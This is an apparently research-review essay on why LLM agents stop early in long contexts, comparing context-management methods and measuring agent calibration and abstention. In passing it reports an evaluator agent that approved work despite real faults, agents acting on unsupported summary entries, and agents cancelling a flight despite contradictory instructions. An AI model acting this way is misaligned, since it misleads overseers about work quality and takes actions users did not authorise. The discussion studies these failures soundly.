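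Confidence alone probably doesn't make a model stop. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that models often keep writing after their activations show strong confidence in an answer. So the higher confidence that models report in long contexts may accompany early stopping without causing it.

Architecture can also change the length of reasoning without new training. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) studied hybrid models, which combine attention with a running memory that gradually fades. Adjusting one memory setting in one direction shortened the models' thinking by about 10% on a set of school mathematics problems. Adjusting it in the other direction lengthened their thinking in all 11 comparisons where enough traces finished. This is some of the better evidence that how a model retains text affects when it stops, but it concerns the running memory, not the dilution of attention.

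### Where each explanation falls short

Dilution doesn't easily explain any case where the meaning of the text matters. Cognition's fix for Devin raised the context limit reported to the model but left the session almost unchanged, so it didn't reduce the competition for attention. Search agents with more signs of struggling also ended inconclusively more often than others with equally long records. An attention head that spreads its weight over 60,000 tokens spreads it just as thinly whether the searches in them succeeded or failed, unless the failures attract more attention.

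Training could explain both cases, because a model can learn to react to anything that appears in its examples. But it could equally explain the opposite result, in which unfamiliar contexts make models reason for longer, so we still need a reason why they reason less. A habit of stopping at a certain position in the context doesn't explain it, since Qwen3.5-27B still wrote more than 16,000 tokens after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Perhaps most long prompts in training came with short answers, as they do when a user asks for a summary, but this is a guess.

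Neither explanation predicts that models will sometimes reason too long in a full context. *LEAPS* (2026) gave models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and allowed another 16,000 tokens of output. On some tasks, many reasoning models, particularly Qwen models, used the entire output limit without giving an answer. In one example, a model was still tracking the positions of swapped cups when it ran out of tokens. The long input was part of the task, so the model had a reason to keep working through it, which it did not have when the added text was unrelated Shakespeare.

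The two causes may also work together. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) finds that training a model to reason creates new specialised attention heads, and it cites work linking particular heads to verification and backtracking. If a model checks its work through such heads, training determines whether they exist and what activates them, but attention dilution could still weaken them as the context grows. Researchers could test this by measuring the same heads on the same problem with and without the added text.

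## What happens when old context is summarised, deleted or moved

If accumulated text makes agents stop early, removing some of it should keep them going. Many harnesses already remove old text to fit long sessions in the context window, so context management is a possible remedy and a way to test what causes early stopping. Shortening the context gets some agents searching again. Whether the extra searching helps depends a lot on what the shortened version leaves out.

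### What the model sees afterwards

After 30 searches, the agent in the opening example has a context of 94,000 tokens, made up of 4,000 tokens of instructions and 3,000 tokens for each search. Suppose each search consists of 500 tokens of the agent's own reasoning and requests and 2,500 tokens of results.

Summarising, which developers call compaction, replaces the whole history with a summary of the work so far. The harness prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to write the summary. With a 2,000-token summary, the next call contains 6,000 tokens. The model can't use any information the summary omits unless it fetches that information again.

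Deleting old results is more selective because it leaves the agent's own words in place. If the harness keeps only the last three results, the context shrinks to 26,500 tokens, of which the agent wrote 15,000. A remark such as "still no match", written after the twelfth search, stays in the context.

Handing work to a sub-agent keeps most of the text out of the main context. In Sun and colleagues' design, the agent calls one tool to open a branch for a sub-task and another to close it and send back a short message. The harness then removes everything between the two calls. If the agent had spread its 30 searches over three branches, each adding 500 tokens for the request and the message, the main context would hold 5,500 tokens.

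The agent can also write its progress and next steps to a file, and a fresh agent can start from that file. With a 2,000-token file, the new context holds 6,000 tokens, the same as after a summary. The two methods can be almost identical in practice. For example, OpenCode, the open-source harness that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues used in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), also puts its summaries in a fresh context.

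### Seven methods on the same questions

Xia and colleagues compared seven methods with a plain agent that keeps everything. Three of the methods summarised the history, either when the context reached a set length (32,000 tokens on BrowseComp), after every ten turns, or when at least half of the last ten turns counted as struggling. Two deleted old tool results. Another combined deletion with summaries, and the last used sub-agents in the style of Sun's team. On BrowseComp, the results in percent, apart from the tool calls, were:

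| Method | Qwen3.5: right | Qwen3.5: inconclusive failure | Qwen3.5: no answer | Qwen3.5: tool calls | GLM-4.7: right | GLM-4.7: inconclusive failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 33.8 | 58.2 |
| Summarise at a set length | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 | 49.0 | 1.4 |
| Summarise every ten turns | 46.6 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 44.0 | 0.2 |
| Summarise when struggling | 45.8 | 4.6 | 37.0 | 53.4 | 46.8 | 1.6 |
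| Delete all but the last result at a set length | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 33.6 |
| Keep results from the last three turns | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| Keep three turns and summarise | 48.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 31.0 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 | 44.0 | 3.8 |

Every method raised accuracy and reduced inconclusive failures. With length-triggered summaries, Qwen3.5's inconclusive failures almost disappeared, but its accuracy rose by only 11.6 points, mostly because more episodes ended with no answer at all. Confident wrong answers account for the rest of the difference, rising from 11.6% to 13.0%.

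Ending with no answer is still better than guessing if wrong answers do harm. Qwen3.5 gave a wrong answer in 45.2% of episodes when it kept its full context, but in at most 15.4% with length-triggered summaries. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, the average score rises from −0.10 to at least 0.31 with summaries, with no penalty for the 36 extra tool calls per question.

The gains were smaller on xbench-DeepSearch, where confident mistakes were the main problem. The best method there raised Qwen3.5 from 56.2% to 62.0% and GLM-4.7 from 56.0% to 60.4%.

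Which method works best also depends on the model. On BrowseComp, sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5 and raised GLM-5.0's accuracy from 44.6% to 60.0%, compared with 54.2% for deletion combined with summaries. Sub-agents helped GLM-4.7 no more than simpler methods that used fewer tool calls. Xia and colleagues conclude that sub-agents suit models with strong agentic ability, but three models are little evidence for a general rule. GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 were also about equally accurate on BrowseComp when they kept their full context, so the benefit may depend on a narrower ability, such as choosing what to delegate.

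### What the extra searching proves

The researchers also varied the length at which Qwen3.5 summarised its history:

| Summarise at | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Right | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 2.4% | 38.0% | 46.6% | 57.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 7.2% | 26.4% | 45.2% | 50.6 |
| 64,000 tokens | 20.2% | 16.0% | 45.0% | 41.7 |

This is good evidence that the text in the context affects when the agent stops, because the model and the questions stayed the same. But accuracy hardly changed. Compared with keeping everything, summarising at 64,000 tokens took about 200 more tool calls for each additional right answer. Lowering the threshold from 64,000 to 32,000 took about 1,000 more tool calls for each further right answer, and the gain was small enough to be chance. Many of the stops that the lowest threshold prevented were probably not very premature, since more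 searching rarely led to an answer.

More searching could explain the higher accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the agents searched more. Telling them to continue had barely worked when the old context stayed in place. Xia and colleagues also ran the plain agent up to eight times per question from a fresh start, discarded attempts that ended in doubt or giving up, and took the most common answer. They did the same with up to four runs of the context management methods. With equal numbers of tool calls, the best context management method was still more accurate on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, but not on xbench-DeepSearch. So at least some of the benefit comes from something other than extra searching.

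A summary removes both length and signs of failure, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the harm. Deletion methods remove only tool results, so the agent's own remarks about being stuck presumably stay. With the same 32,000-token trigger, deletion left far more inconclusive failures than summaries did, 19.4% against 2.4% for Qwen3.5 and 33.6% against 1.4% for GLM-4.7. We would expect this if signs of failure caused the harm. However, the contexts also stayed longer after deletion, and a summary might encourage an agent to continue by listing what remains to be done.

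A cleaner test, which Xia and colleagues didn't try, would pad each summary with irrelevant text until the context was as long as before. If the agent gave up again, length would be the likely cause, but if it kept searching, the likely cause would be the failures.

Shortening the context can also lower accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. It got 47.8% right with a window large enough to keep everything, 38.6% with summaries and 42.0% with sub-agents, although it made more tool calls with either method than without. After reinforcement learning, it scored 54.0% with everything kept, 52.7% with summaries and 62.0% with sub-agents. In the sub-agent training, the researchers penalised the model for filling up the main context and for straying from an assigned sub-task. Some models evidently need training to use sub-agents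 before the method improves their accuracy.

### Notes that keep a list of failures

In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) present AdaCoM, a system in which a small manager model can rewrite, merge or delete any message in an agent's context before each of the agent's steps. They trained the manager mainly on whether the agent's final answer was right, and left the agent itself unchanged.

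On BrowseComp-Plus, AdaCoM raised the average accuracy of four agents from 24.2% to 33.6%. With AdaCoM, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5-Air gave fewer wrong answers and less often gave up within ten steps without a definite answer. Kimi-K2's main problem was continuing pointlessly rather than stopping early. On an average question, 42.6% of its tool calls were repeats, and with AdaCoM it reached the step limit much less often.

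In successful runs, the manager's notes often listed rejected candidates and searches that had found nothing, along with the task's requirements and the conditions still to check. The agents could see what had failed and continued anyway. If a record of failure does make agents stop, simply knowing that a search failed is probably not the cause. The cause could be the volume of useless results or the agent's repeated remarks about being stuck.

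In one run with GLM-4.5-Air, the manager intervened 11 times, and 10 of those times it only updated a note of about 1,000 tokens and left the search results alone. At first the note recorded that no suitable candidate had been found. The manager later added a current lead and a list of conditions to verify, and the agent checked every condition before it answered. The improvement in this run seems to come more from a good checklist than from a shorter context.

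The gains depended on training the manager, not just on shortening the context. Before training, the same manager could cut and rewrite in the same ways, but average accuracy fell to 22.0%. The trained managers also cut more for weaker agents. The average context after editing was about 1,900 tokens for DeepSeek-V3, the least accurate agent on its own, and 7,000 for GLM-4.5-Air, the most accurate. Yi and colleagues think that stronger agents can use detail that confuses weaker ones. They also suggest that a small manager may paraphrase too poorly to help a strong agent much.

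Notes can cause an agent to stop early. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked with the manager trained for Qwen3-Max, the notes often looked like a report, and Gemini tended to write a report instead of searching further, sometimes giving up without a valid answer. The agents in Hristov's experiments similarly copied the terseness of their notes.

### Letting the agent choose when to summarise

When an agent's context is summarised each time it reaches a fixed length, the summary can come at a bad moment. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which the agent had to verify four facts to arrive at "Medusa mushroom". A summary erased facts the agent had already verified, which led it to guess "Morel Mushroom" prematurely.

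In their alternative, the harness regularly asks the model whether to summarise now and gives it a short list of criteria. It should summarise after settling a sub-question or when it is closing in on an answer, but not in the middle of a derivation or when it is stuck. The model has to support its decision with quotations from its own record. Average accuracy on three search benchmarks was:

| Agent | No summaries | Summaries at 30% of the window | Model chooses, with criteria |
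|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% | 54.7% | 59.2% |

Letting the model choose when to summarise also cost about half as much per question as using no summaries, because each later call included less text. Without the criteria, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 41.0%, no better than on the fixed schedule, so it seems to have been poor at recognising when a summary would help. The models often summarised long before they had filled 30% of the window, so some of the gain may come from shorter contexts rather than better timing.

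Li and colleagues advise against summarising when an agent is stuck. This is hard to reconcile with the failure view, which implies that a stuck agent has the most to gain from a cleared record. Xia did the reverse, triggering summaries when the agent struggled, and this worked about as well as summarising on a fixed schedule. Neither team compared Li's rule with Xia's directly.

Li and colleagues also counted how often summaries changed a small Qwen model's answers to olympiad problems. Over 12 rounds of summarising, 1,486 answers went from wrong to right and 1,009 from right to wrong, so 40.4% of these changes were for the worse. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the model continued working after each summary. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%, which shows how much accuracy badly timed summaries can lose.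 No real harness could follow that rule, because it would need to know the right answer.

### What summaries lose and what they add

The training runs for T1, the command-line agent, include an extreme case of lost history. In one run, Yang and colleagues set a summary length that didn't fit the context budget. As a result, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, so the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Average turns in this run rose from 22 to 30 as agents repeated forgotten work, and more agents hit the time limit.

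Summaries that don't fail outright still lose a lot of information. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) starts with tasks that an agent reliably solves, cuts the agent's working context to about a tenth of its size partway through, and lets it continue. The success rate after the cut was between 46.0% and 68.5%, depending on which model shortened the context. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), the length of a summary barely depends on how much text it covers, so a longer history presumably loses more.

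*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first when context is summarised. A summary might record that a drug works against several related enzymes but drop the measurements for each one. An agent needs this kind of detail to test a candidate answer against several precise clues.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents succeeded less often as their context budget shrank, even when they could look up the lost information again. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), the share of tasks solved on all three attempts fell faster than the share solved at least once, so the agents became less consistent before they lost the ability to solve the tasks. Both results fit the steeper decline that Mittal found in compressed histories.

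Summaries can also drop instructions. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. "Run the tests before you finish" is an instruction about how to work, so a summary could plausibly drop a check the user had asked for.

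Summaries sometimes cause damage by adding unsupported information. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 26,881 entries from summaries by GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. Up to 17.9% of entries, and up to 67.7% of open to-do items, had no basis in the tool results or the previous summary. Min and Chen then traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, and 3 contradicted a tool result.

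In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the list, and the agent sent every title it had. A few other entries presented a partial result as complete, which could easily lead an agent to finish too soon.

Removing entries without a source raised the share of tasks solved by 2.1% to 8.9% in all three runs. It could also remove an agent's own doubts, such as "the 2013 date is still unconfirmed", because these might have no source in the tool results. Nobody seems to have measured how often summaries preserve such doubts. If a summary turns "probably" into a plain statement, the agent has little reason to check the claim again.

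Keeping the full history worked best in one of Min and Chen's tests. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% with ordinary summaries. Summarising also raised the average number of steps from 12.1 to 18.6. The full histories peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, so their length probably caused little harm that summaries could remove.

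### Resets and newer models

A summary may not help a model that hurries because it thinks its session is nearly over. Anthropic's engineers therefore restarted Claude Sonnet 4.5 from written notes, which they call a context reset. They stopped using resets with Claude Opus 4.5. Resets made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and time, and depended on the notes containing everything the next agent needed. Anthropic hasn't published success rates for summaries and resets on the same tasks, so the evidence for resets is its engineers' experience with one model.

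Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that with summaries alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp however large its budget for summarising and continuing. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic says its models have become better at choosing what to remember, although the newer ones are presumably also better at searching. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes did raise its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, from 60.4% to 67.2%.

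The quality of such notes varies a lot. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files of notes but had only reached the second town. Two of the files said nearly the same thing about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had written ten files and won three gym badges. One of its files contained lessons from its failures, which is further evidence that a well-kept record of failure can help an agent.

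For some current models, it may hardly matter when context is summarised. Salle and colleagues had agents replicate research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, and varied the threshold for summarising context from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold, even though GPT-5.4 summarised many times per run at the lowest and at most about twice at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent summaries, scoring 0.38 out of 1 on replicating papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards.

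This doesn't contradict Froger's finding that old text made Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 less accurate, because Froger's sessions kept up to 900,000 tokens, much of it from earlier tasks. Agents on long coding tasks also have an advantage over search agents, because they can reread their work on disk. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file, but this worked no better than an ordinary summary.

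A fresh context doesn't make an agent a strict checker either. In a later harness, Anthropic gave the testing to an evaluator agent that hadn't built the software. At first, this agent would find real faults, decide they weren't serious and approve the work anyway. It also tended to test superficially. Its developers had to revise its prompt several times before they found its judgements reasonable.

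## Can an agent's confidence tell it when to check, answer or abstain?

An agent with an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right could use it to decide whether to check, answer or abstain. But long contexts seem to raise confidence in some cases and lower it in others. Irrelevant text made Qwen3-32B more confident in a nearly finished solution, while agents at the end of long searches often wrote that they couldn't confirm their answers.

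Both findings can be true because they concern different situations. Rodionov and colleagues changed only the irrelevant text, so the rise in confidence did not come from a change in the evidence. In a long search the evidence also changes, and 30 failed searches are a good reason for an agent to be less confident.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a long context doubles the odds a model assigns to its answer being correct. An agent whose evidence supports 80% confidence (odds of 4 to 1) would then state 89%, and one whose evidence supports only 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would state 18%. Both agents would be overconfident, although the second would still be much less confident than the first. To measure the two effects together, researchers would have to add irrelevant text to both successful and failed searches.

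### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose an agent answers 20 questions, stating 90% confidence on ten of them and 60% on the other ten. It is well calibrated if about nine of the first ten and six of the second ten are right. If only six and three are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points in each group. Its ratings are still useful, because the answers it rates higher are right twice as often.

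An agent that states 75% every time and gets 15 of 20 answers right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. A measure called AUROC shows how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The overconfident agent scores 0.65, while the one that always states 75% scores 0.5, no better than chance.

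Coding agents do poorly on both counts, as Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found with 100 difficult software tasks. They had a second copy of each model estimate the chance of success, either from the record of the unfinished work or from the finished patch (the proposed code change). The average estimates were:

| Model | Actual success | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished patch |
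|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the record grew, so a longer record doesn't always make a model surer. The prompt told the raters to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop barely helped predict which runs would fail. AUROC during the work ranged from 0.49 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. An agent that quit whenever its confidence dropped below some level would abandon good runs nearly as readily as bad ones.

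Estimates were much higher for finished patches than at the three-quarter mark. The raters of finished patches could inspect the changed code but not the record of how the agent had produced it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that these raters gave higher estimates because the patches looked plausible.

### From confidence to a decision

In the scoring used so far, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If no further check or search is worthwhile, an agent whose answer is right with probability $p$ should give it only when $p - (1-p)L$ is above zero, that is, when

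$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 when a wrong answer loses one point and 0.75 when it loses three. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining.

The option to check changes when an agent should answer or abstain. In the opening example, a perfect check deducted 0.05 points and a wrong answer deducted one. Checking was therefore better than answering at once if the agent was less than 95% sure, and better than abstaining if it was more than 5% sure. A confidence of 40% is a reason to abstain only if checking is impossible or deducts too many points.

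These thresholds assume that the stated confidence is accurate. GPT-5.2-Codex's reviewers gave its patches a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% worked. If the agent submitted every patch with a penalty of 1, the reviewers' estimates would imply an average score of 0.46, but the actual average would be −0.30.

Even accurate confidence isn't always enough to tell an agent whether to check. Two agents can both be 60% sure of their answers when only one has a useful search left to run. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a related point in *Scores Are Not Decisions* about choosing which tools to give an agent before it starts. A perfectly calibrated estimate of the probability that the chosen tools are sufficient can still lead to the wrong cut-off for adding tools, because the decision depends on the benefits and drawbacks of adding more.

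### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then scores better on average than abstaining at any confidence above zero, so developers who train and select models for high scores favour those that guess. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses three points. The main benchmarks would have to adopt this, since a few extra honesty tests couldn't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

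Penalizing wrong answers can change which model looks better. MiniMax-M2.5 scored slightly higher than GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, but it usually guessed when it was stuck, while GLM-4.7 more often gave up. If models lost a point for each wrong answer, MiniMax would average −0.23 and GLM-4.7 0.06.

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because in the same comparison GLM-4.7 often gave up even though guessing carried no penalty. Penalties also have little effect on a model that overestimates its chance of success. An agent that puts that chance at 73% will still submit its work when the threshold is 50%, even if the real chance is 35%.

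Another objection, a commercial one, is that people may prefer an assistant that always answers. Also, a penalty that suits a wrong film title is far too small for a wrong drug dose. These are reasons to let users set the threshold, but they don't justify benchmarks that don't penalize mistakes.

Training models to abstain is also harder than changing a score. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents to abstain rather than give ungrounded answers. It warns that simply adding unanswerable questions or example refusals to the training data makes behaviour highly unpredictable, and instead uses a reward that adapts during training.

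### Agents that should not act

An agent can abstain from taking an action, such as changing a booking or a file, as well as from giving an answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was safe to carry out, and the other differed by a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent got the pair right only if it acted on the first and declined or asked for clarification on the second.

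On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini were better at declining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at declining. We would expect the second pattern if developers mainly reward finished tasks, but the study doesn't test the cause.

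In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only partway through, 74% of the failures to abstain happened after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result. The agents that called search results useless and then searched again behaved similarly. Some agents recognised the problem too late, including seven models that cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

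The two leading models also show that caution can reduce the number of tasks completed. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%. If one request in ten calls for abstention, Gemini would handle about 88% of requests correctly and Opus about 77%. Opus could still be the better choice where a wrong action does far more harm than an unnecessary refusal. Some of its failures to complete tasks may also reflect limited ability rather than caution.

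### What a doubtful answer is worth

Search agents' doubts are more informative than those of the coding agents. Xia and colleagues published enough detail to work out how often confident and doubtful answers were right. Each cell gives the share for confident answers, then for doubtful ones:

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 74%, 6% | 97%, 66% | 70%, 7% |
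| GLM-4.7 | 79%, 17% | 97%, 88% | 67%, 21% |
| GLM-5.0 | 80%, 10% | 97%, 72% | 68%, 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76%, 4% | 95%, 51% | 65%, 8% |

Confident answers were right more often than doubtful ones in every case, but the accuracy of doubtful answers varied widely between benchmarks. If a wrong answer loses one point, agents should withhold their doubtful answers on BrowseComp and give them on BrowseComp-Plus, where at least half were right. If it loses three points, an answer needs a 75% chance of being right to be worth giving, and even the confident answers on xbench-DeepSearch fall short of that. A harness would therefore need an estimate of how often a model's doubtful answers are right on each kind of question.

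Xia and colleagues also measured how well a confident ending predicted a right answer for Qwen3.5:

| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were right (precision) | 77.9% | 98.1% | 69.2% |
| Right answers that were confident (recall) | 93.9% | 79.6% | 97.5% |

The second row shows that if Qwen3.5 abstained whenever it wasn't confident, it would lose about 6% of its right answers on BrowseComp, 20% on BrowseComp-Plus and 3% on xbench-DeepSearch.

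The researchers used the same endings to filter repeated attempts at a question, keeping only the confident ones. They then chose an answer by majority vote, or picked the shortest attempt or the one with the fewest turns. Across the three benchmarks, the filter raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and selection method. With majority voting, it raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 52.7% to 62.3% on BrowseComp, but only from 64.3% to 65.3% on xbench-DeepSearch, where confident mistakes were more common.

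The agent's doubts seem to carry information beyond the length of the search. Long episodes more often end in doubt, so the filter could be helping just by removing them, but it still raised Qwen3.5's BrowseComp accuracy from 56.7% to 63.0% when the method already picked the shortest attempt. This result doesn't show whether a confident answer is as reliable after 150,000 tokens as after 20,000.

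The filter also never abstained. If no confident answer remained, it used all the attempts. A version that abstained in those cases would give fewer answers and probably get a higher share of them right.

### Training an agent to predict its own failure

An agent's confidence may improve if training rewards it for good forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, with every action, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The main part of the reward for a stated confidence $q$ was

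$$R = 1 - (q - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

On household tasks in a text simulation, four versions of the training each reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the reduction in the gap came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no gap.

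The ranking also improved, though less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara found that the agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one on the same task. This could help an agent decide at the start whether to hand a task to a person, but it would help much less with deciding whether to abandon the current attempt and try again.

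In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training did help the agent tell attempts at the same task apart during the first few steps, but the benefit disappeared over the full episode. Although these results come from small models, they give little reason to expect that improvements in early forecasts will last as the context grows.

Long episodes also make forecasts look better than they are. Failed attempts tend to take more steps, so an agent whose confidence falls over time will appear to predict failure. When Hathidara included every step, ranking the steps by number predicted the outcome at least as well as the trained confidence did. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the model's token probabilities from the whole episode, whereas earlier methods typically used only the final action. Any method that uses the whole episode needs to predict the outcome better than a step count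 does.

### Runs that agree with each other

If an agent reaches the same point in several runs, perhaps it has settled on an answer and can stop. This signal wouldn't depend on what the agent states. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested a version of this idea by recording the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B while it answered 100 questions that required looking up facts, ten times each.

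When the activations at the fourth step were more alike across runs, the number of steps varied less between runs (a correlation of −0.35). But the runs had often retrieved the same text, and the similarity of that text predicted the variation in steps better (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the link between activations and variation in steps almost disappeared. There was also no such link on the harder half of the questions.

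Stable behaviour did not indicate a right answer. Activations were about as similar on questions that the model usually got wrong with the same answer as on those it usually got right. This comparison is weakened by the scoring, which probably marked some right answers as wrong. It counted 23 questions as wrong in all ten runs, but a more lenient method later put the model's accuracy on the same questions at 92%. A linear classifier trained on the activations also failed to predict which individual runs were right, though it relied on the same scoring.

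After the third step, Mehta and Datta also told the model to commit to a strategy. This made its runs 28% less variable than a neutral message of the same length did, but no more accurate. An agent can therefore settle on a strategy without having found better evidence. Their measure doesn't show whether it settled too early, because that depends on whether more evidence would have changed its decision.

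### Separate verifiers and outcome predictors

A separate verifier can judge the work without having to defend it. It can still be too lenient, as Anthropic found when its evaluator agent excused real faults. The verifier's instructions seem to matter. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, the share of failed patches given a 70% or higher chance fell from 72% to 45%.

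In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the new field out of the output, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The patch failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost 52 cents instead of 23, and their benefit depended on the model. GPT's reviewers lowered their ratings by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so they became less overconfident but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's reviewers lowered their ratings more for bad patches, although the samples were too small to be sure.

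A verifier can also watch the agent while it works. In Wan, Ling and colleagues' *COMPASS* (2025), a monitor can interrupt the main agent and tell it to stop, verify its answer or change its plan. Another component rewrites the context as short notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp was 16.8% with search tools alone, 26.4% with an added tool for reflecting on its progress, and 29.8% with a further tool for managing its context. It reached 35.4% when separate components took over reflection and context management. This last gain could come from the monitor, the notes or both. Most of the total improvement came from adding the two tools to a single agent.

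Other predictors learn from finished runs. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes a model that compares an unfinished attempt with a few earlier successes and failures on the same task. The model uses only the agent's actions and their results. The agent's written reasoning added no useful information, so an agent's remarks about being stuck may add little to what its actions already show.

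This predictor can tell attempts at the same task apart, which Hathidara's agent mostly couldn't. On complete runs it reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95. The researchers also used it to stop unfinished runs when it predicted either success or failure with at least 90% confidence. On a customer-service benchmark, it stopped 45% of runs and predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those. On a benchmark of software function calls, it stopped 37% and was correct for 90%. Stopping early saved 20% of the steps on the first benchmark and 16% on the second.

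On simulated medical consultations, the method's early predictions were close to chance, though it partly accounted for this by not intervening in most of those runs. It also failed on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. The biggest obstacle for users is that it needs several finished attempts at the same task, with known outcomes. Developers have these during training, but someone asking a new question doesn't.
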